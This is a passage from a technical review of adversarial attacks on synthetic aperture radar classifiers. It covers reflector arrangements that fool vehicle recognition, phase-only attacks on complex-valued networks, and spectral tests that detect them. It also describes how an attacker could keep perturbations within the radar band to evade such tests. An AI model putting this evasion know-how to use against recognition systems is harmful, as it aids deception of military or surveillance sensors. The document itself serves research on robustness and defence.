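| Setting | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, optimised, angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors, random arrangement | 7.4% |
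| Four reflectors, optimised on views 90° apart | 37.0% |
| One reflector, angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, angle known exactly | 99.2% |

The random arrangements serve as a control because they have the same angular coverage. They rarely fooled the classifier, so extra bright points alone do not explain the result. In the first version of the study, eight reflectors reached 88.3% and four reached 65.8%.

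The fall from 99.2% to 47.3% shows how much the attack depends on knowing the exact viewing angle. SMGAA's rates were obtained with that knowledge. Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank their attack against earlier ones because each study models and limits its perturbations differently, and an unrealistic simulation can easily give a high fooling rate.

The radar's operator can also counter an attack with a 69.1% success rate by imaging the vehicle from several well-separated directions. If the results were independent, the radar would misclassify the vehicle on all three of three passes in only 33% of cases. The real figure could be higher, because some vehicles are probably easier to disguise than others.

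It is unclear whether SAIPAS adds its reflectors coherently, because Lemeire and colleagues do not specify whether they take the magnitude before or after adding the reflector image to the MSTAR chip. They justify the sum by the superposition of scattered fields, which holds for complex values, and their focusing algorithm produces complex images. Even complex addition would not recover the true phase difference between the reflectors and the vehicle, because they position the reflectors relative to a box fitted around the vehicle's bright pixels, and that fit cannot be accurate to a few millimetres. Coherent addition with an arbitrary phase would still give a fair average over many views, whereas adding magnitudes would exaggerate the reflectors wherever they overlap the vehicle.

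SAR-PAA, another 2025 attack, may avoid the problem. Lemeire and colleagues write that it calculates the scattering from the target and the surrounding reflectors together, then forms an image. If it keeps the complex field throughout, the returns interfere as they would in a real radar.

The joint calculation also matters for signals that bounce between the reflector and the hull. SAIPAS models neither these signals nor shadowing. Lemeire and colleagues criticise SMGAA for using shadow regions where no signal arrives, but in their own simulation a reflector behind the vehicle can remain fully visible. They acknowledge that this may overstate the range of angles the reflectors cover.

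The reflectors' brightness is also partly an assumption. MSTAR stores its images on an arbitrary scale, so Lemeire and colleagues adjusted the simulated signal until a reflector facing the radar matched the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest pixels. They argue that a different scale would only require a different reflector size.

Finally, each arrangement was tested at new angles, but only on the same parked vehicle in the same field. In the first version of the study, the search used views 10° apart and the test used views 2.5° apart. Lemeire and colleagues add that an arrangement is no longer optimal if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

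## Attacks that change only the phase

Changing only the radar phase cannot affect a classifier that uses only amplitude, but it can affect a network that takes complex pixels as input. In *Perturbing the Phase*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) introduced Phase Attacks, which change each pixel's phase but not its amplitude. On satellite radar images, phase changes alone made every network they tested fail completely. They know of no earlier study that tested phase perturbations on complex inputs.

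### Gradients and budgets for complex pixels

A gradient attack needs to know which way to move each pixel. For a complex pixel X = u + iv, the loss L is an ordinary real number that depends on both u and v. Such a function has no complex derivative in the usual sense, because the ratio of the change in L to the change in X depends on the direction of the change. Wirtinger calculus gets around this by combining the two real slopes into one complex number:

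g = ∂L/∂X* = ½(∂L/∂u + i·∂L/∂v)

The star marks the complex conjugate. If the pixel changes by a small amount dX, the loss changes by

dL = 2·Re(g*·dX)

For a step of fixed length, this is largest when dX has the same phase as g. The Wirtinger gradient therefore points in the direction of steepest ascent, as an ordinary gradient does. For example, if L = |X|², then g = X, and the loss rises fastest when the pixel gets brighter without changing its phase.

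Eilers and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation with a complex L∞ norm, the largest value of |Z − X| over all pixels, where Z is the altered pixel. Each pixel may move anywhere within a disc of radius ε around its original value. The complex version of FGSM moves it to the edge of that disc:

Z = X + ε·exp(iφ_g)

where φ_g is the phase of g. Someone who treated the real and imaginary parts as two separate channels and limited each to ±ε would get a square instead of a disc. The corners of the square are 1.41ε from the centre, so the same ε would allow a larger change. The disc is also the better choice for radar, because the zero point of radar phase is arbitrary. Turning every pixel by 45° leaves the disc as it was but changes which perturbations fit in the square.

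### How far a pixel may turn

A Phase Attack adds the condition |Z| = |X|, which keeps the pixel on a circle around the origin. Turning it by an angle θ changes it by

|X·exp(iθ) − X| = |X|·|exp(iθ) − 1|

The square of the last factor is (cos θ − 1)² + sin² θ = 2 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2). The pixel therefore moves a distance of 2|X| sin(θ/2), the length of the chord between its old and new positions. Setting this equal to ε gives the largest permitted turn:

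θ_max = 2·arcsin(ε/(2|X|))

The formula is undefined when ε > 2|X|, since no angle has a sine above one. When ε ≥ 2|X|, the whole circle lies inside the disc, so the attacker may choose any phase.

The table gives the limits for ε = 0.01. The last column converts each phase rotation into the change in distance that would cause it at X-band, where a full cycle corresponds to about 15 millimetres.

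| Amplitude | Largest turn | Equivalent movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7° | 0.03 mm |
| 0.2 | 2.9° | 0.12 mm |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.24 mm |
| 0.03 | 19.2° | 0.8 mm |
| 0.01 | 60° | 2.5 mm |
| 0.005 or less | Any phase | Up to 7.5 mm |

In clutter with a mean amplitude of 0.03, about 2% of pixels are dark enough to take any phase. At ε = 0.03, the share rises to about 18%.

As with additive attacks on amplitude, the attack has most of its freedom in dark pixels. This has some physical justification, because receiver noise also turns the phase of dark pixels further than that of bright ones. The noise adds a complex number whose typical size does not depend on the pixel's brightness. According to ESA's *Sentinel 1 Product Definition* (2016), this noise is weaker in the satellite's stripmap mode than the echo from ground with a backscatter of −22.2 dB. On ground with a backscatter of −10 dB,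 noise at that limit would turn the phase by about 10° (one standard deviation), so a turn of a few degrees at a single pixel is not unusual.

Eilers and colleagues do not state how they scaled the radar data's pixel values, so readers cannot convert a budget of 0.01 into degrees of phase for a typical pixel in their experiments.

### Single steps, repeated steps and the Magnitude Attack

The single-step Phase Attack first determines whether to increase or decrease the phase of each pixel. Multiplying g by X* subtracts the pixel's phase from the gradient's. The imaginary part of the product is the slope along the circle, and the real part is the slope towards or away from the origin. The attack increases the phase by the full permitted angle if the imaginary part is positive and decreases it by the same angle if the imaginary part is negative.

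Pixels with a free phase follow different rules. Let ψ be the angle between the gradient and the pixel. If the gradient points outwards from the circle (ψ below 90°), the attack adds the gradient to the pixel and rescales the result to the original amplitude. If it points inwards, the attack follows the gradient across the circle until it reaches the other side:

Z = X + α·exp(iφ_g), with α = −2|X| cos ψ

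This turns the pixel by 2ψ − 180°. A gradient that points at the origin gives a half turn, as it should. But a gradient at 91° to the pixel gives a turn of only 2°, even though changing the phase has the most effect when the gradient is nearly at right angles to the pixel. To first order, the best point on the circle has the same phase as the gradient, which requires a turn of ψ. The outward rule has a similar weakness, because a gradient much shorter than the pixel barely turns it. The published single step therefore uses only part of the freedom it has at dark pixels.

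The iterative versions start from a random point in the search space and take several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. One of them adds momentum, as MI-FGSM does. Eilers and colleagues compare each Phase Attack with an unrestricted attack built in the same way that can change both amplitude and phase within the disc.

They also designed the opposite of a Phase Attack. The Magnitude Attack keeps the phase and moves the amplitude by up to ε:

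Z = max(0, |X| + ε·sign(Re(g·X*)))·exp(iφ_X)

Here φ_X is the phase of the original pixel, and the maximum stops the amplitude from becoming negative, which would flip the phase by half a cycle. This is FGSM on the amplitude image with the original phase put back afterwards.

For bright pixels, one step of the unrestricted attack should raise the loss by 2ε|g| per pixel, compared with 2ε|g||sin ψ| for the Phase Attack and 2ε|g||cos ψ| for the Magnitude Attack. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction relative to the pixel, |sin ψ| and |cos ψ| both average 0.64. The Phase and Magnitude Attacks should then be equally strong, each raising the loss about 64% as much as the unrestricted attack.

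### Results on radar and MRI data

The radar images came from *S1SLC_CVDL*, a set of 276,571 patches from the Sentinel-1 satellite. Each patch has 100 by 100 complex pixels in two polarisation channels. In the HH channel, the radar transmits and receives horizontally polarised waves. In the HV channel, either the transmitted or the received waves are vertically polarised instead. The patches show Chicago, Houston and São Paulo in May 2021. They belong to seven land-cover classes, such as forest, water and high-rise buildings, so the task is quite different from recognising vehicles in MSTAR.

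Eilers and colleagues also used prostate MRI scans, because MRI, like SAR, produces complex-valued images. On each dataset they trained real-valued and complex-valued versions of ResNet and ConvNeXt, two common designs for image classifiers. They divided every score under attack by the same network's score without an attack.

On the radar data, the iterative Phase Attacks drove every network's score to zero at all budgets of 0.01 and above. The unrestricted attacks did not do so at any strength tested. Both kinds of attack did more damage on the MRI data, where the score sometimes reached zero at a budget of 0.005. With a single step, the unrestricted attacks were instead stronger than the Phase Attacks on both datasets, as the first-order calculation predicts. Magnitude Attacks were generally the weakest.

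Adversarial training with unrestricted attacks also improved resistance to Phase and Magnitude Attacks, though neither was used in training. It did not change how the attacks compared with one another.

Phase strongly affects land-cover classification, even though a good classifier of farmland and forest could ignore the random phase of speckle. A network that receives complex pixels has to learn to ignore it. Its first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, which reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phases, just as radar echoes do. Even a network that measures only brightness and texture may compute them from intermediate values that depend on phase. An attacker can then disturb the network's measurement of brightness without making any pixel brighter or darker.

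Comparing the Phase and Magnitude Attacks gives better evidence of this sensitivity. For a bright pixel, both attacks search a line about 2ε long, the Phase Attack along the circle and the Magnitude Attack across it, so their search spaces are about the same size. If the Phase Attack does more damage, either the networks respond more strongly to phase than to an equal change in amplitude, or the search along the circle is easier.

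### Why the unrestricted attack fell short

The higher success of the iterative Phase Attacks cannot mean that phase-only attacks are stronger in principle. Every phase-only perturbation of size ε is also a permitted unrestricted perturbation of size ε:

{Z : |Z − X| ≤ ε and |Z| = |X|} ⊂ {Z : |Z − X| ≤ ε}

Unrestricted perturbations include all phase-only ones, so the worst unrestricted perturbation must be at least as harmful as the worst phase-only one. A Phase Attack brought the score to zero at ε = 0.01, so an unrestricted attack could have done the same. The unrestricted optimiser failed to find those perturbations or any equally harmful ones, even at larger budgets, which also allow every perturbation that fits within 0.01.

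Eilers and colleagues call the ranking surprising for this reason. They suggest that restricting the attack to phase makes it easier for the iterative optimiser to find a good solution. Changes in amplitude may raise the loss quickly at first, which would explain why the unrestricted attack does better with one step, but lead to perturbations from which further steps gain little. Without those changes, the optimiser may progress more slowly at first but reach a higher loss.

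The search settings could also be responsible. Eilers and colleagues do not report how many steps their iterative attacks took, and each unrestricted step has a fixed length regardless of how steep the loss is. An attack with too few steps, or steps that are too long near the end, can fail to reach a solution. Their printed formulas also limit each step to a disc around the current image, which would let the total change exceed ε. This is presumably a misprint, since they define the budget around the original image.

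Researchers could measure how much the optimiser matters by starting the unrestricted attack from the result of the Phase Attack and keeping the most harmful perturbation found. By construction, this attack could not do worse than the Phase Attack. Current scores under the unrestricted attacks overstate how robust these networks are, which also affects any comparison between real-valued and complex-valued networks that relies on those scores.

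### What an unchanged amplitude image hides

Eilers and colleagues argue that phase perturbations are especially likely to go unnoticed, because people usually look only at the amplitude image and the phase image is too noisy to interpret. This is true, but it also means that visibility can't be used to measure the size of a perturbation. PSNR, SSIM and every other score calculated from the amplitude image would be perfect at any ε, even if the attacker replaced every phase with a random one.

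However, the amplitude stays the same only at the original pixel positions. If software interpolates the complex image onto a finer grid before taking the amplitude, the new pixels depend on the phases of their neighbours. Multilook images also depend on phase. ESA produces them by dividing the radar's frequency band into overlapping parts, making a separate image, or look, from each, and averaging the looks. For one stripmap beam, it takes two looks of 881 Hz each from a band of 1,586 Hz along the flight path. A phase change moves energy from one part of the band to another. In the earlier example of two pixels with values 3 and 1, flipping the sign of the second swapped the two Fourier coefficients, 4 and 2. A look made from the first coefficient alone would therefore have half the amplitude after the attack. A defender who has both the complex image and an independently delivered multilook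 image of the same pass could compare them.

A second pass over the same ground would be less help in detecting the attack. If an attacker shifts the phase of half the pixels by θ and the rest by −θ, independently of the scene, the coherence between the two passes is multiplied by cos θ. That factor is 0.995 for a shift of 5.7° and 0.944 for a shift of 19.2°. Ordinary changes in vegetation would hide losses that small.

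### The radar's frequency band

The radar's limited bandwidth provides a much better test. A focused complex image usually has more pixels than its resolution requires, so its Fourier spectrum fills only part of the available frequency range, and the rest should be almost empty.

For their scatterer attack, Peng and colleagues derived settings from the MSTAR files of 85 samples along each axis, padded to 128. With these settings, at most 85² = 7,225 of the complex image's 128² = 16,384 Fourier coefficients are nonzero, so more than half of the spectrum is empty.

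Now suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation δ whose values are random, average zero, and are unrelated from one pixel to the next. Let σ² be the average of |δ|² at each pixel, and N = 128. Each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation is a sum over all pixels,

D_k = Σ δ_j exp(−2πi k·j/N)

where j is the position of a pixel and k is a frequency. Squaring the sum gives a term |δ_j|² for each pixel plus cross terms between different pixels. The cross terms average zero because the pixels are unrelated, and the phase factors have size one, so

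E|D_k|² = N²σ²

The result does not depend on k. The perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, and the share that lands outside the band equals the share of coefficients outside it:

1 − (85/128)² = 1 − 0.441 = 0.559

About 56% of the energy falls where the radar records nothing.

This applies to a Phase Attack if the direction of the phase rotation varies randomly from pixel to pixel. With a mean clutter amplitude of 0.03 and a budget of 0.01, nearly every pixel moves by the full 0.01. The energy outside the band is then about 5% of the clutter's total energy (−13 dB), whereas in an ideal image it would be zero. Receiver noise does not obscure this difference much, because it passes through the same processing and ends up inside the band.

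Real chips have some energy outside the band. Rounding adds a little, and so does cutting a chip out of a larger image, especially if a bright point lies near the edge. A defender would have to measure the usual level on genuine chips first. The 56% figure is also only a reference value, since nobody has measured the spectrum of an actual Phase Attack. Network gradients may be similar at neighbouring pixels, which would make the perturbation smoother and keep more of its energy inside the band. In the extreme case, rotating every pixel by the same angle changes the spectrum only by a common phase. Changing the distance to the whole scene by a fraction of a wavelength has the same effect, so a classifier that changed its answer would clearly be wrong.

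Energy outside the band could be part of the reason Phase Attacks work. The training images contained almost none of it, so the networks did not learn how to respond to it. Filtering the attacked images back to the band before classification would test this. The filter would barely affect genuine images, so it would also be an easy defence to try. Eilers and colleagues did not include this test.

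### The band of Sentinel-1

Their radar images occupy a different band. ESA samples stripmap images at the radar's natural rates, so the pixel spacing in range depends on the receiver's sampling frequency, and the spacing along the track depends on the pulse rate. Comparing these rates with the processed bandwidths gives the share of the spectrum in use.

For beam S1, the pixels are 1.5 metres apart in range. Since the echo travels out and back, this corresponds to a sampling frequency of c/(2 × 1.5 m), or about 100 MHz, where c is the speed of light. The range bandwidth is 87.6 MHz, or 88% of the sampling frequency. Along the track, ESA gives about 46,800 lines for 25 seconds of data, or 1,872 lines per second. The bandwidth in that direction is 1,586 Hz, or 85% of the line rate. Multiplying the two shares shows that the band fills about 74% of the sampled spectrum, so about 26% of pixel-independent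 noise falls outside it.

| Beam | Band used in range | Band used along track | Noise outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 88% | 85% | 26% |
| S2 | 89% | 87% | 23% |
| S3 | 87% | 99% | 14% |
| S4 | 88% | 87% | 24% |
| S5 | 87% | 99% | 14% |
| S6 | 87% | 84% | 27% |

These figures could be off by a few percentage points because ESA rounds the pixel spacing to a tenth of a metre. The product identifier that Mohammadi Asiyabi lists for the Chicago scene in *S1SLC_CVDL* shows that the satellite used beam S1, so the 26% figure applies to that scene.

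The test is thus weaker for Sentinel-1 than for MSTAR, but a quarter of the perturbation's energy should still be easy to find in a nearly empty region. The spectrum inside the band also has a known shape, because ESA's processing applies a window that, for most beams, halves the amplitude at the edges of the band compared with the centre. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would stand out most near the edges.

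### Attacks that stay inside the band

An attacker who expects a band test can keep the perturbation within the band during the search. After each step, the attacker takes the Fourier transform of the total perturbation, sets every coefficient outside the band to zero and transforms back. This projection gives the closest perturbation within the band in L2 norm. Some pixels may then exceed ε, but scaling down the whole perturbation until its largest pixel change equals ε keeps it within the band.

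If amplitude may change along with phase, restricting the perturbation to the sensor's band weakens the attack fairly little. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies and the budget is an L2 norm, the best perturbation inside the MSTAR band raises the loss, to first order, by √0.441, or 66%, of the increase from the best unrestricted perturbation. For beam S1 of Sentinel-1, the fraction is √0.743, or 86%. To match the unrestricted attack, the attacker needs a budget about 1.5 times as large on MSTAR and 1.2 times as large on Sentinel-1.

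Keeping the amplitude fixed as well is much harder, because projecting onto the band changes the amplitudes, and restoring them pushes energy back out of the band.

Counting equations shows roughly how much freedom the attacker has left. For small turns, pixel j changes by i·X_j·θ_j, so the attacker can choose 16,384 angles in an MSTAR chip. To stay in the band, the change must have no energy at the 16,384 − 7,225 = 9,159 frequencies outside it. Each of these coefficients has a real and an imaginary part, which makes 18,318 equations. Turning every pixel by the same angle always satisfies them, but with more equations than unknowns, one would in general expect no other solution.

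If this is right, the radar could not have recorded the result of a small phase-only attack on an MSTAR chip, whatever the budget, unless the attack shifts every pixel's phase by the same amount. An image's amplitudes nearly determine its phases when its band is sufficiently narrow, though they do not on their own. Researchers in optics use the same fact to reconstruct lost phases from measured intensities, a problem known as phase retrieval.

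If a share q of the frequencies lies outside the band, the constraints remove a share 2q of the attacker's freedom to choose phases, and none is left once q exceeds one half. MSTAR is just past that point, at 56%. On Sentinel-1, the attacker keeps about half of this freedom for beam S1 (1 − 2 × 0.26) and about 72% for beams S3 and S5. A Phase Attack that passes the band test may therefore be possible on the data that Eilers and colleagues used, even though it seems impossible on MSTAR.

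This is only a counting argument. A defender must tolerate some energy outside the band, and an attacker can use that tolerance to make small changes that fit the band only approximately. Nobody appears to have tested how much such changes could affect a classifier.

### Other attacks on complex and polarimetric data

There seems to be little else in the literature. Cui and colleagues (2024) cite more than a dozen attacks on SAR classifiers, and none of the titles mentions complex-valued or polarimetric classifiers. Titles do not always reveal what kind of data a classifier takes as input, but nearly every attack study uses MSTAR amplitude chips, which also suggests that such work is rare.

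Zhou and colleagues found that the Fourier phase of adversarial perturbations is crucial, but they studied photographs, which have no radar phase. Neacşu and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on how much a complex-valued network can amplify a perturbation, and developed a way to train networks to stay within it. According to Eilers and colleagues, this approach relies on non-negative networks and does not suit deep networks.

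The few published attacks on complex SAR data include the Phase and Magnitude Attacks and the complex versions of FGSM and related methods. A scatterer attack that added complex responses instead of magnitudes would be a natural addition and would pass the band test without projection.

With two polarisation channels, a phase change can also alter the phase difference between them, which can carry information about the ground. Eilers and colleagues' attack may rotate the phases of a pixel's HH and HV values by different amounts. HV echoes are usually weaker, so the same ε allows a larger rotation in HV unless the channels are scaled separately. Over most natural ground, the two channels are nearly uncorrelated and their phase difference means little. In built-up areas they can be correlated, and a large enough change in the phase difference could correspond to a different arrangement of buildings.

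Many polarimetric classifiers take a covariance matrix as input instead of the complex pixels. For two channels h and v, this matrix contains the averages of |h|², |v|² and h·v* over a small window. A Phase Attack on the pixels can change only the average of h·v*. If, within each pixel, it shifts the phase of both channels by the same angle, that average doesn't change either, and the attack has no effect on such a classifier.

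An attacker who edits the covariance matrix itself faces a different limit. No real scene can produce a matrix that violates

|⟨h·v*⟩|² ≤ ⟨|h|²⟩·⟨|v|²⟩

where the angle brackets mark the averages. An ordinary additive attack that treats the entries as separate channels can easily break this rule, particularly where the two channels are strongly related and the two sides are already almost equal. A defender can check it at every pixel without a clean image for comparison.

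## Amplitude classifiers and complex-data classifiers compared

Attackers can exploit phase only if the classifier receives it, so a complex-data classifier is worth using only if it has some advantage over an amplitude-only one, such as higher accuracy or better resistance to other attacks. In recent comparisons between similar networks on MSTAR, complex input has added at most about one percentage point of accuracy. The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret.

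### Three designs

An amplitude-only network takes one real number per pixel, |z|. A two-channel real network takes the real part u and the imaginary part v as separate images, as an ordinary network takes the colour channels of a photograph. A complex-valued network keeps the two parts together and multiplies each pixel by a complex weight:

(a + ib)(u + iv) = (au − bv) + i(bu + av)

An ordinary real layer with two inputs and two outputs has four independent weights. The corresponding complex layer has only two, the real and imaginary parts a and b of its complex weight, and uses each twice. A complex-valued network is therefore a two-channel real network with restricted weights. Because of this restriction, rotating the phase of every input pixel by some angle rotates every weighted sum by the same angle, which an unrestricted two-channel network has to learn from examples.

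Replacing each real channel with a complex one increases a network's parameters and computation. In *End-to-End Full Complex-Valued Domain SAR Target Classification Neural Network* (Fang, Guan and colleagues, 2024), doing this to an amplitude network raised the number of parameters from 4.58 to 9.44 million and nearly quadrupled the computation per chip. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that complex-valued networks typically need large training sets and give little insight into how they use phase.

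Some designs combine the two approaches. Yang and colleagues first use the complex pixels to find a small set of scattering centres whose combined responses reproduce the image, then pass the rebuilt images to a small network adapted from real-valued designs. The first step should remove much of a noise-like perturbation, because such a perturbation does not resemble a scatterer's response. But the network also receives the original image, so the perturbation can still reach it.

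### How much accuracy phase adds

Fang and colleagues measured 97.24% accuracy on MSTAR with an amplitude network and 98.19% with a complex-valued network of the same depth. The difference is 23 of the 2,426 test chips, and the complex-valued network had twice as many parameters. The most accurate of the seven networks they tested used amplitude alone and reached 99.63%, compared with 99.42% for their own complex-valued design.

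Training choices can affect accuracy more than phase does. In the same comparison, the amplitude network A-ConvNet scored 97.20% after training with deliberately blurred chips but no other augmentation. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) gives the network's originally published accuracy, with augmentation designed for MSTAR, as 99.13%. The difference of 1.93 percentage points is twice the gain from complex input. An amplitude-only accuracy of 99.13% also leaves little room for phase to improve results on MSTAR.

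*Magnitude Is All You Need?* (Gunasekar and Rangarajan, 2026) compares five ways of encoding MSTAR data for simulated quantum circuits. In models that combined a quantum circuit with ordinary network layers, amplitude alone worked best, with 99.57% accuracy on three classes and 71.19% on eight. In purely quantum models, which had only 184 to 224 trainable parameters, adding phase raised accuracy by up to 21.65 points. Perhaps phase helps most when a model is too small to make full use of the amplitude. However, two of the designs average phase angles over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which discards most of the phase relations between neighbouring pixels and treats 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. The study is therefore weak evidence about what phase could contribute in a better design.

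*Graph-based Active Learning for Semi-supervised Classification of SAR Data* (2022) also found that adding phase to amplitude changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Older studies reported much larger gains. *SurReal* (Chakraborty, Wang and Yu, 2019) presented a complex-valued network that ignores a constant phase offset, and *C-SURE* (2020) and *Co-domain Symmetry for Complex-Valued Deep Learning* (Singhal, Xing and Yu, 2021) developed the idea further. All three papers compared their networks with two-channel real-valued networks on MSTAR.

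| Study | Two-channel real | Complex-valued |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 89.77% | About 98% |
| *C-SURE* | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Singhal and colleagues | 66.9% | 96.1% |

The complex-valued results are within about three percentage points of one another, while the real-valued baselines range from 66.9% to 99.1%, so the reported gain depends mostly on how good the baseline is. The *C-SURE* baseline was a ResNet50 more than a hundred times the size of the complex-valued network, so the complex-valued network's clearest advantage in that study was efficiency. A standard complex-valued network in Singhal and colleagues' test reached only 89.1%.

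Chakraborty and colleagues also fed different inputs to one real-valued network. Amplitude alone gave 94.46%, better than the real and imaginary parts together, and all three gave 96.87%. The amplitude is √(u² + v²), so the third channel added no new information. The two-channel network apparently failed to learn this calculation, which may be why it did worse than the amplitude-only network.

Theory gives some reason to expect a small gain. *Complex-Valued vs. Real-Valued Neural Networks for Classification Perspectives* (2020) found that complex-valued networks benefit when the phase is informative or when the real and imaginary parts are correlated. Neither condition holds for a single pixel of ordinary speckle, so any gain has to come from relations between pixels or from strong scattering centres. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reparameterized Complex-valued Neurons Can Efficiently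 Learn More than Real-valued Neurons* that it remains unknown when, and by how much, complex-valued networks outperform real-valued ones.

Phase is more likely to help classification in images with several polarisation channels, where phase differences between channels can describe the ground. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* lists results on a set of farmland images from Flevoland in the Netherlands. An early network scored 92.46% in 2016, and a later complex-valued one scored 96.2%. But a compact three-layer network given selected polarimetric features then reached 99.3%, so the choice of features may matter more than complex arithmetic.

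### Phase changes before and after focusing

Phase edits made after the processor has focused the image don't affect an amplitude-only classifier, but amplitude edits can. If an attacker may change each complex pixel by up to ε, that pixel's amplitude can change by at most ε, so the attack on an amplitude-only network is an ordinary L∞ attack with the same budget.

Phase errors in the raw echoes, however, can alter the amplitude of the image. The processor adds many echoes to form each pixel, and their phases determine how they reinforce or cancel one another. The effect depends on how the phase error varies along the flight path.

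| Phase error in the echoes | Effect on the amplitude image |
|---|---|
| Constant | None |
| Linear | The image shifts sideways |
| Quadratic | Bright points smear out |
| Sinusoidal | Ghost copies appear beside bright points |
| Random from pulse to pulse | Bright points fade and the background rises |

The sinusoidal case is easy to work out. For a small phase error of a·sin(2πmt), where t runs from 0 to 1 along the flight path, each echo is multiplied by approximately

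1 + (a/2)·exp(2πimt) − (a/2)·exp(−2πimt)

The first term gives the correct image. Each of the others is a linear phase error, which produces a copy of the image shifted by m resolution cells and scaled by a/2. At X-band, an uncorrected vibration of half a millimetre towards and away from the scene produces a phase error of about 0.2 radians. A scattering centre of amplitude 0.8 then has two ghosts of amplitude 0.08, which stand out against clutter of amplitude 0.03.

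Such errors occur without any attacker. In an article on correcting them, Griffith names uncompensated aircraft motion and errors in the transmitter and receiver as sources. His method measures the phase history of a stationary point target, compares it with the theoretical history, and removes the difference from the raw data.

Fang and colleagues tested quadratic errors by adding a parabolic phase to partly processed MSTAR data. They trained every network on sharp chips and on chips with errors of 10 to 25 radians, then tested with errors of up to 50 radians. If these figures are the phase errors at the ends of the flight path, an error of Q radians spreads a point over about 1.27Q resolution cells. At 10 radians, that is about 13 cells, or four metres.

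| Network | Input | No error | 30 radians | 50 radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Amplitude | 97.24% | 88.09% | 54.70% |
| A-ConvNet | Amplitude | 97.20% | 79.97% | 23.30% |
| FEN | Amplitude | 99.63% | 94.77% | 50.04% |
| Complex version of the basic network | Complex | 98.19% | 93.03% | 62.94% |
| CV-Net | Complex | 98.85% | 97.11% | 74.69% |
| Fang and colleagues' network | Complex | 99.42% | 97.69% | 88.05% |

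The complex-data networks handled large errors better. A plausible reason is that defocusing changes the phases of the image's spectrum but not its magnitudes, so a suitable complex filter could reverse it. Taking the amplitude of the image discards information that this filter would need.

Part of the advantage, however, comes from network design rather than complex input. In an ablation by Fang and colleagues, a basic complex-valued network scored 62.08% at 50 radians. Three design changes, including filters of several sizes and complex-valued class labels, raised this to 88.05% with the same input. On sharp images, the basic network scored 92.87%, lower than any of the amplitude networks in the table.

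Perturbed echoes can also serve as training data. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018) describes adversarial learning on simulated targets in which the perturbation alters the complex response before image formation. The processor then forms the amplitude image from the altered response, as it would with recorded echoes, so the image is consistent with the imaging process.

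### Adding phases to an amplitude attack

Most published attacks on SAR classifiers produce an amplitude image. To test one on a complex-data network, the attacker must choose a phase for every pixel, and this choice can matter as much as the attack. Suppose the attack raises a clutter pixel from 0.03 to 0.06. The pixel's complex value moves by 0.03 if it keeps its original phase and by 0.09 if it takes the opposite phase, even though the amplitude image is the same in both cases.

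Keeping the original phases is the obvious choice for pixel attacks such as FGSM because it gives the smallest change to the complex pixel values for a given change in amplitude. However, the resulting image may not stay within the radar's frequency band.

An attack that warps the image should interpolate its complex values, so that neighbouring pixels can interfere. One that redraws speckle should generate complex random numbers and filter them to the radar's band before taking amplitudes. One that simulates reflectors should add their complex responses to the scene.

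If the researcher instead invents new phases, the experiment needs a control that combines the unattacked amplitudes with the same new phases. A complex network that fails on the control is reacting to the phases, so its failure on the attacked image is weak evidence about the amplitude attack.

### Do complex-valued networks resist attacks better?

Eilers and colleagues compared real and complex-valued versions of ResNet and ConvNeXt under the unrestricted attacks, which can change both amplitude and phase. They repeated the comparison after adversarial training on attacked images. The table shows which version lost performance more slowly as the budget grew.

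| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, ResNet | Complex | Complex |
| Radar, ConvNeXt | Complex | Complex |
| MRI, ResNet | Complex | Complex |
| MRI, ConvNeXt | Real | About equal |

On the radar data, both the real and complex networks began to lose performance at a perturbation budget of 0.005, but the real networks declined faster. On the MRI data, adversarial training helped the complex networks more, which removed the real ConvNeXt's lead. The written discussion is inconsistent about the number of exceptions, with one passage describing only one case in which the real network was more robust and a later one referring to two experiments.

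Eilers and colleagues describe the inputs as complex, and their results confirm that the real-valued networks received phase, so this was not a test of amplitude-only classifiers. On the radar data, the iterative Phase Attacks reduced the real-valued networks' scores to zero, which would be impossible if those networks had used amplitude alone. Their description does not specify whether the networks received real and imaginary parts or amplitudes and angles. The format could affect robustness, because an angle jumps from 180° to −180° when a pixel's phase rotates slightly past 180°. For a network that takes angles as input, that tiny rotation would produce the largest possible change in the input value.

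The bigger difficulty is that the unrestricted search was too weak on the radar data. At budgets of 0.01 and above, it missed damaging perturbations that the Phase Attacks found, so any lead the complex networks kept at those budgets is due to the weak search rather than greater robustness. The complex networks could still be more robust at smaller budgets.

Eilers and colleagues report that even the weakest attack, a single step, generally harmed the real networks more than the strongest iterative attack harmed the complex ones. Complex networks may really be that much more robust, but this result makes a weak search more likely, perhaps because their loss is harder for this optimiser to increase. A fairer comparison would count a network as fooled if any of several attacks succeeds. It would also train each design several times, because two networks of the same design can differ in robustness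 by chance, and would include an amplitude-only network with the same budget.

An earlier study reached a favourable conclusion about complex networks with a different defence. Yeats, Chen and Li (2021), in *Improving Gradient Regularization using Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, used gradient regularisation, which penalises a network during training if its loss changes steeply with the input. A common form minimises

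L + λ·‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, a small gradient limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. The defence requires no knowledge of the attack, and it is much cheaper than adversarial training with multi-step attacks. Yeats and colleagues found that it worked better in complex-valued networks than in real ones of comparable size and cost, and that the result came close to real networks with multi-step adversarial training.

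However, the complex-valued networks took real-valued inputs. According to Duke University's *Imaginary Numbers Protect AI From Very Real Threats*, they classified house numbers and items of clothing. The study therefore suggests that complex arithmetic inside a network can help a defence, but it provides no evidence about networks that receive radar phase. Nobody appears to have repeated it on SAR data.

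### Phase changes that a classifier should ignore

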